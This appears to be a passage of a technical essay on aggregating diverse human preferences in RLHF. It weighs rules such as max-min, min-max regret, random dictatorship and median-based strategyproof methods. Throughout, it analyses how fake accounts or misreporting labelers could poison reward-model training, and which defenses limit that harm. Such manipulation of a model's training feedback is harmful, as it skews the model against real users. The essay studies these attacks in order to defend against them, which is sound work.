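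A reward-model developer could ask a random sample of users to judge pairs of responses on which a proposed group disagrees with everyone else. If the group made up 5% of users, a sample of 100 people would contain about five members, and the chance of finding none would be 0.6%. If it made up 0.5% of users, the developer would need to ask about 1,000 people to be equally sure of finding a member. Confirming that a smaller group exists therefore requires a larger sample, unless the developer knows a country or profession in which to look for it.

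The company also needs reason to trust the people in the sample. If 5% of all accounts are fake, about 5% of a random sample will be fake too. The company could sample only verified users, or only accounts that existed before the group appeared, though the second rule would exclude a community that had just arrived.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) explains why some verified data may be unavoidable. Suppose half the data are real and the other half are a copy with a different average. No algorithm can tell from the data alone which half is real, but an algorithm can often produce a short list of candidate estimates that includes an accurate one. A small verified sample can then identify the accurate estimate, and the number of verified data points needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

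Later work applies this idea to crowds in which most workers are unreliable. *A Data Prism* (2017) shows that the number of verified answers needed does not have to grow with the number of questions. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) reduces the amount of labeling needed by also asking workers to compare items. Both papers assume that the questions have correct answers. With preferences, several candidate groups may be real, so a developer can't stop after confirming one of them.

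### Delaying a group's influence

The company could also wait before letting a new group affect other people. X already lets notes that seem helpful collect more ratings before it settles their status. At $3 per account per month, keeping fifty fake accounts active for three months instead of one raises the cost from $150 to $450. That is a weak deterrent, so waiting helps mainly by giving the company time to question a random sample.

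An attacker can also wait and build up a good record before attacking, while honest newcomers start with none. Tertulino and colleagues make this criticism of systems that award trust for past behavior.

A company could let a new group's reward function guide the answers its own members receive right away, and delay only its effect on the training of a shared model. Members of a real group would then get much of the benefit without waiting, while the harm from a fake group would be mostly limited to the fake accounts. This would not work for a company that trains one model for everyone, and each new reward function would still need a safety check. A company would also have to decide how much weight the group should eventually get, and it could choose a rule that removes the incentive to misreport preferences.

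### The cost of false alarms

Even an accurate screen can reject many real groups if most of the groups it examines are real. Suppose a company considers 100 proposed groups, ten of which are fake. If its screen catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly rejects 10% of the real groups, it will reject nine fake groups and nine real ones. If only one of the 100 were fake, about ten of the 11 groups it rejected would be real.

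These mistakes would probably fall mostly on small communities, which have fewer members to turn up in a random sample and are more likely to have arrived through a single forum or employer. A company could reduce the harm by gathering more evidence before rejecting a group that fails the screen. It could leave the accounts active, keep their comparisons and invite some of their owners to verify their identity privately. If it later found it had admitted a fake group, it could delete that group's reward function and retrain any model that had used it. Wrongly rejecting a real group would be harder to correct, because its members might stop giving feedback or leave.

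## How much weight a newly found group should get

A new group can pass every check and still want answers that other users dislike. If everyone shares one chatbot, the company needs a rule for combining the groups' rewards. The rule also determines how much harm a detection error does, because the harm from a fake group depends on how much influence it has.

Suppose a company is choosing between two policies, or ways for the trained chatbot to behave. Policy P gives 99% of users a reward of 1 and the other 1% a reward of 0. Policy Q gives everyone 0.6. A company that maximizes the average reward chooses P, which averages 0.99. A company that uses a max-min objective maximizes the reward of the worst-off group, so it chooses Q, where that group gets 0.6 instead of 0.

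If the 1% are real people, max-min keeps them from getting a useless chatbot, and everyone else loses 0.4. If they are fake, 1% of the accounts have set the policy, and every real user loses 0.4 with no benefit to anyone.

The same conflict arises with other numbers. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a policy that raises the reward by some amount for most preferences and lowers it by the same amount for a small set that was already badly served. This policy raises the average reward whenever the small set makes up less than half the total, but a rule based on the worst case rejects it.

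Even a company that cares only about the worst-off real user should choose Q only if it is more than 40% sure that the small group is real. If the group is real with probability q, that user's expected reward is 0.6 under Q and 1 − q under P, because P gives the worst-off real user 1 if the group is fake and 0 if it is real.

### Weighting groups by size

The simplest rule weights each group by its share of the population:

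average reward = share_1 × reward_1 + share_2 × reward_2 + …

Under this rule, a group with 1% of the accounts gets 1% of the weight, whether it is real or fake. That weight may do little to protect a real group, as P and Q show.

Standard training can give a majority more influence than its size warrants. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that, when subpopulations disagree, RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO) can amplify the majority's preferences by several orders of magnitude. Much of this amplification happens in the final stage of training, as in the earlier example where a 66% preference became 99%.

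The pooled reward model itself can give each group a weight closer to its share of labelers. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study chatbots that choose randomly between two answers with the probabilities the pooled model predicts. They prove that choosing this way has the same expected effect on everyone's reward as picking a random labeler for each question and following that person's choice. The proof assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the questions in training match those in use.

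Random dictatorship lets a randomly chosen person decide. In the example, it would use P 99% of the time and Q 1% of the time, giving the majority 0.996 on average and the small group 0.006.

Exact proportionality requires knowing what share of people rank each answer first, which can't always be worked out from pairwise votes. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an upper limit on that share. If only 20% of people prefer an answer to some particular alternative, at most 20% can rank it first. The method finds this limit for each answer and divides it by the sum of all the limits to get the answer's probability. With just two answers and a 70–30 vote, the chatbot gives them 70% and 30% of the time.

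The method also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group with share w of the population can't push its favorite answer's probability above (w + 1) / 2. For a 1% group that limit is 50.5%, which is a weak guarantee, but the limit is often much tighter. It falls to 1% if everyone else prefers the same alternative to the group's favorite.

Showing minority favorites more often means showing the majority's favorites less. On MovieLens rankings of 20 movies, the fully proportional version beat a random choice in 60% of comparisons, while standard RLHF did so in 78%. However, RLHF gave some people's first choices zero probability, while the proportional version gave every movie a probability at least 49% as large as the share of people who ranked it first.

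### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the max-min objective to language models:

choose the policy that maximizes: (lowest average reward of any group) − (penalty for moving away from the reference model)

Their method first sorts people into a preset number of groups and fits a reward function to each, using a form of expectation–maximization, as EM-DPO does. It then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest reward under the current chatbot and updates the chatbot to raise that group's reward.

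They tested this using GPT-4 to simulate annotators. In one test, the max-min chatbot beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons judged by the first group's preferences and 60.0% judged by the second's. A chatbot trained with a single reward model, with ten times as many users from the first group as from the second, scored 55.1% and 45.1%. The test used only 50 prompts, so each score has a standard error of about 7 points.

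The first group lost nothing under max-min, but that may be because the two groups' wishes were compatible. In a smaller test, one group wanted positive movie reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can be both. The case of P and Q is harder because helping one group hurts the other.

A small new group also supplies less data for its reward function. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF performs significantly worse when some groups have much less data than others. The paper's own method improves the estimates by learning traits that the groups share, which helps less if the small group has little in common with the others.

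Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, use DPO instead of a separate reward model. They add each person's known group to the prompt and minimize the largest loss of any group. After each comparison, the program updates the weight of that person's group:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(step size × loss)

It also corrects for group size, so a small group's weight can grow as fast as a large one's.

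A group can have a high loss even when the model is serving it well. If a group's members choose at random, their loss can't fall below ln(2), or 0.69. A group that picks its favorite 90% of the time can reach 0.33. With a step size of 0.1, 100 updates at those losses would make the random group's weight grow about 40 times as much as the other group's. Fake accounts could therefore waste a lot of training effort by answering at random.

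Max-min has a different measurement problem because it compares reward levels between groups. Adding 5 to every reward in one group's function can change which group is worst off without changing any predicted choice. Developers therefore have to decide what counts as zero for each group before they can say which is worst off.

### Regret, blends and floors

Min-max regret avoids the problem of choosing a zero. A group's regret is how much reward it loses because the company didn't choose the best policy for that group:

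regret = (group's reward under its own best policy) − (group's reward under the chosen policy)

The company chooses the policy that makes the largest regret as small as possible. Any constant added to a group's rewards appears in both terms of that group's regret and cancels out. Chakraborty and colleagues use a similar difference to measure how badly a single reward model serves each group, but they train with a max-min rule.

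If P and Q are the only options, P gives the small group a regret of 0.6, and Q gives the majority a regret of 0.4. Min-max regret therefore favors Q. But if the chatbot can choose between them at random, the best mix uses P 40% of the time, which gives both groups an expected regret of 0.24. The mix would be the same if the small group had only one member, so a fake group would have a lot of influence.

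Fakes who answer consistently can also exaggerate their regret. Under the Bradley–Terry model, picking an answer 90% of the time implies a reward gap of 2.2, and picking it 99.9% of the time implies a gap of 6.9. Developers could rescale every group's rewards to run from 0 to 1, but then a group with mild preferences would count as much as one with strong preferences.

Another option is to blend the average with the worst case:

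score = λ × average reward + (1 − λ) × worst-off group's reward

P scores 0.99λ and Q scores 0.6, so the company switches from Q to P when λ rises above 0.61. If the small group were one in a million users, the company would switch at 0.60. A blend limits how much the majority can lose, but it barely distinguishes a tiny group from a larger one. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that pure max-min may be too conservative and also explore a compromise with the average.

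*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao and Li, 2026) uses an optional penalty that keeps the groups' weights close to equal. This stops one group from taking all the weight, but equal weights ignore size too. With two groups, P would average 0.5 and Q 0.6, so Q would still win. If an attacker split fake accounts into four groups alongside one real group, equal weighting would give the fake groups 80% of the total weight. Keeping the weights close to the groups' population shares would avoid this. In the two-group example, Q wins only if the 1% group gets more than 40% of the weight, so capping that group's weight at ten times its population share, or 10%, would keep P ahead.

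*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a rule that minimizes a chosen quantile of the groups' losses. With 20 groups and a 95% quantile, the company could ignore the worst-served group. This would limit the harm from one fake group, but it would also mean ignoring a real group if that group were the worst served.

Wojtowicz and colleagues instead maximize average reward while keeping every person or group above a minimum. They show that this is the same as maximizing a weighted average, with extra weight only for those who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Setting the minimum as high as everyone can reach at once gives the max-min result, and with a lower minimum the majority gives up less reward.

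The table compares these rules when the company can mix P and Q at random. The last column shows how much each real user loses, compared with P, if the small group is fake.

| Rule | Use of P | Majority's reward | Small group's reward | Loss if the group is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the average | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | 99% | 0.996 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Average with a floor of 0.3 | 50% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
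| Min-max regret | 40% | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Max-min | 0% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Every rule that gives the small group more also lets a fake group take more from everyone else. Wojtowicz and colleagues found a similar tradeoff on Community Alignment, with 2,387 annotators. Under both average-maximizing and random-dictatorship rules, some people did worse than if the chatbot had chosen at random. Guaranteeing each person a minimum prevented this but lowered the average, mostly because a few people's minimums were hard to meet. If those few had been fake accounts, everyone else would have been worse off because of them.

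### When real people misreport their preferences

Removing fake accounts doesn't stop a real person from exaggerating their preferences. A training method is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result for themselves by misreporting their preferences, whatever others report. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing methods, including MaxMin-RLHF, are not strategyproof.

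In one example, the system maximizes the total reward of two labelers. Answer A gives each of them 0.5. Answer B gives the first 0.75 and the second nothing. If both are honest, the system chooses A, with a total of 1 against 0.75. But the first labeler can pretend to dislike the feature that the second one likes, so that A appears worth 0 to the first labeler. The reported totals are then 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the system chooses B. The first labeler gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

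For Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that maximizes a cautious estimate of average reward, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. The labeler does this by claiming an extreme preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about. For MaxMin-RLHF, they prove only that a labeler can benefit from misreporting, not that the damage can be this large.

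Preventing all such manipulation can also make the policy much worse. Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of labelers, so with 100 labelers it could achieve as little as 1%. The proof uses a classic result about voting, which says that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. The fixed voter may disagree with everyone else, and the two options may both be bad.

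Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this limit with additional assumptions and a median. If five people's weights on brevity are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, the median is 2. If the last person claims a weight of 300, the median stays at 2, while the average jumps from 1.8 to 61.2. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Fit a separate set of preference weights to each labeler's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, draw a region that probably contains the weights the labeler reported.
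3. Take the median weight on each feature across labelers, for every combination of weights that these regions allow.
4. For each policy, find the lowest reward that any of these medians would give it.
5. Choose the policy for which that lowest reward is highest.

The last two steps guard against errors in the estimated weights. With n comparisons per labeler and d features, the most a labeler can gain by misreporting is proportional to √(d/n), apart from a logarithmic term. The gain also depends on how well the labeler's comparisons cover the features. If everyone is honest, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most:

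constant × √(d/k) + constant × k × √(d/n)

This again leaves out logarithms and the quality of coverage. The first term shrinks as labelers are added, but the second, k√(d/n), grows unless each labeler makes many more comparisons. With 32 features and 1,000 labelers, bringing the second term down to 0.1 would take 3.2 billion comparisons from each labeler. The bound describes a worst case, so a real system might need far fewer.

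The guarantee also assumes that the system can adjust every feature independently, for example by making answers shorter without removing sources. And it relies on the median approaching the average as the number of labelers grows, which doesn't happen in a divided population. In the earlier example, where 70% of people like short answers and 30% like long ones, the median reward gap is +2.2 and the average is 0.88.

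A median would therefore largely ignore a 1% group, whether real or fake. Strategyproofness also applies only to a single labeler, so it doesn't limit what someone with fifty accounts can gain, and anyone who controls most of the accounts can set the median.

Wojtowicz and colleagues identify another strategyproof family, which settles each question by a vote. The vote counts which answer each person prefers but not how strongly, so exaggerating doesn't help. Random dictatorship belongs to this family, and a single model can approximate its average effects as closely as the company likes. But random dictatorship's worst-case loss has no limit. If 99 people slightly prefer one answer and one person desperately needs the other, it gives the person in need the wrong answer 99% of the time. The loss was limited on the four datasets the researchers tested, which covered kidney allocation, food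 donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

### Discarding outliers before helping the worst-off

A company might try to make max-min safer by first removing suspicious data. The idea comes from distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model for the worst case among a range of possible populations. When the groups are unknown, DRO can concentrate on the examples that the model fits worst, which may be errors or may come from a neglected minority.

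*DORO* (2021) tested this problem on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. DRO was unstable on the original data and became stable after the researchers removed likely outliers. Flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data made it unstable again. The paper's remedy is to discard the worst-fitting examples at every training update and train for the worst case on the rest. *Contextures* (2025) reports that this method is much better and more stable than DRO, but objects that a poorly fitting example is not necessarily an outlier.

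The objection is serious for preference groups because the choice of policy can depend on the filter's threshold rather than on whether the group is real. Under policy P, the small group is exactly the worst-served 1% of users. A filter that removes the worst-served 1% would delete the whole group, and the company would choose P. If the filter removed only 0.5%, half the group would remain, and the company would choose Q under max-min.

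Similar filters have caused this harm in federated learning. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes research showing that defenses against malicious participants can exclude honest ones with rare data, particularly from minority groups.

Newer methods give better guarantees against bad data, but not against a well-made fake group. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) separates corruption of the training data from later changes in the population. If an attacker can replace a share ε of the examples, the method's error is proportional to √ε under certain conditions. But an attacker who can replace 1% of the examples could erase a real group of that size, and no algorithm could recover it from what remains. Cao and Li allow corrupted labels in worst-group training, but their method starts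 with a list of groups, so it assumes someone has already decided which groups to include.

Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, show when the data can separate real groups from fake ones. They study clusters of points rather than reward models. If the fakes make up a smaller share of the data than the smallest real group, and the groups are far enough apart, an algorithm can recover every real group without adding false ones. If the fakes make up a larger share, they can form clusters that look just like the smallest real group. An algorithm that must find every real group then has to return at least this many candidates:

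number of real groups + (fake share / smallest real group's share)

If there are two real groups, the smaller at 1%, and fakes total 5%, the list needs at least seven entries, and the algorithm can't identify which five are fake.

Outlier removal can therefore spare a real minority that is larger than all the fakes combined, but a smaller one needs outside evidence, such as identity checks or answers from a random sample of verified users. A company could keep every candidate group on the list, weight unconfirmed groups by size, and apply max-min only to confirmed ones. A fake group would then have little influence unless it passed the check, but a real one would not get the stronger protection of max-min until it was confirmed.

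### Giving each group its own model

If the company can serve P to the majority and Q to the small group, the majority gets 1 and the small group gets 0.6, so neither has to give anything up. If the small group is fake, only the fake accounts receive Q. Separate models therefore remove the conflict and most of the incentive to fake a group, as long as one group's data don't affect another group's model.

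The solution is more complicated when people belong to several groups. A user might be a teacher, live in Nigeria and prefer short answers, but can receive only one answer at a time. K overlapping groups can form up to 2^K combinations, and training a separate model for each would leave very little data per model. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) handles this by learning a probability for each answer in each group. For a user in several groups, its algorithm, GLHF, combines those groups' probabilities, then updates them from the user's single comparison.

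GLHF provably does well for every group at once, in that no fixed way of answering would beat it by much among any group's members. But the guarantee is weaker for small groups. With four possible answers, ten groups and a million users, it limits the best alternative's advantage to 0.07 for a group with half the users and 0.50 for a group with 1%. An advantage of 0.50 means winning 75% of comparisons and losing 25%. Reaching the same guarantee for a group with one-tenth the share of users takes about ten times as many users in total.

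Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. They measured distortion, which is the reward from a group's best fixed policy divided by the reward the group gets. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with a standard method that treats everyone alike. The groups were known in advance, and the algorithm had access to each person's membership. A newcomer whose group is unknown would need a default model, so the company would still have to choose an aggregation rule for that model.

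Separate models are also still subject to limits that apply to everyone. GLHF keeps every user's answers within the same Kullback–Leibler distance of a reference model. Suppose the limit is 1 nat. If the reference model gives one group's favorite answer half the time, that group can receive it every time. If it gives another group's favorite only 1% of the time, that group can receive it at most about 36% of the time. The same limit therefore restricts a group more when its tastes are unusual. Safety rules can have this effect too, but relaxing them for one group would let an attacker get dangerous answers by creating that group.

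Some decisions affect people other than the user. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of allocating kidneys. A hospital can let each doctor choose how long an AI system's explanations should be, but if two groups prefer different rules for allocating kidneys, it can't give the same kidney to two patients.
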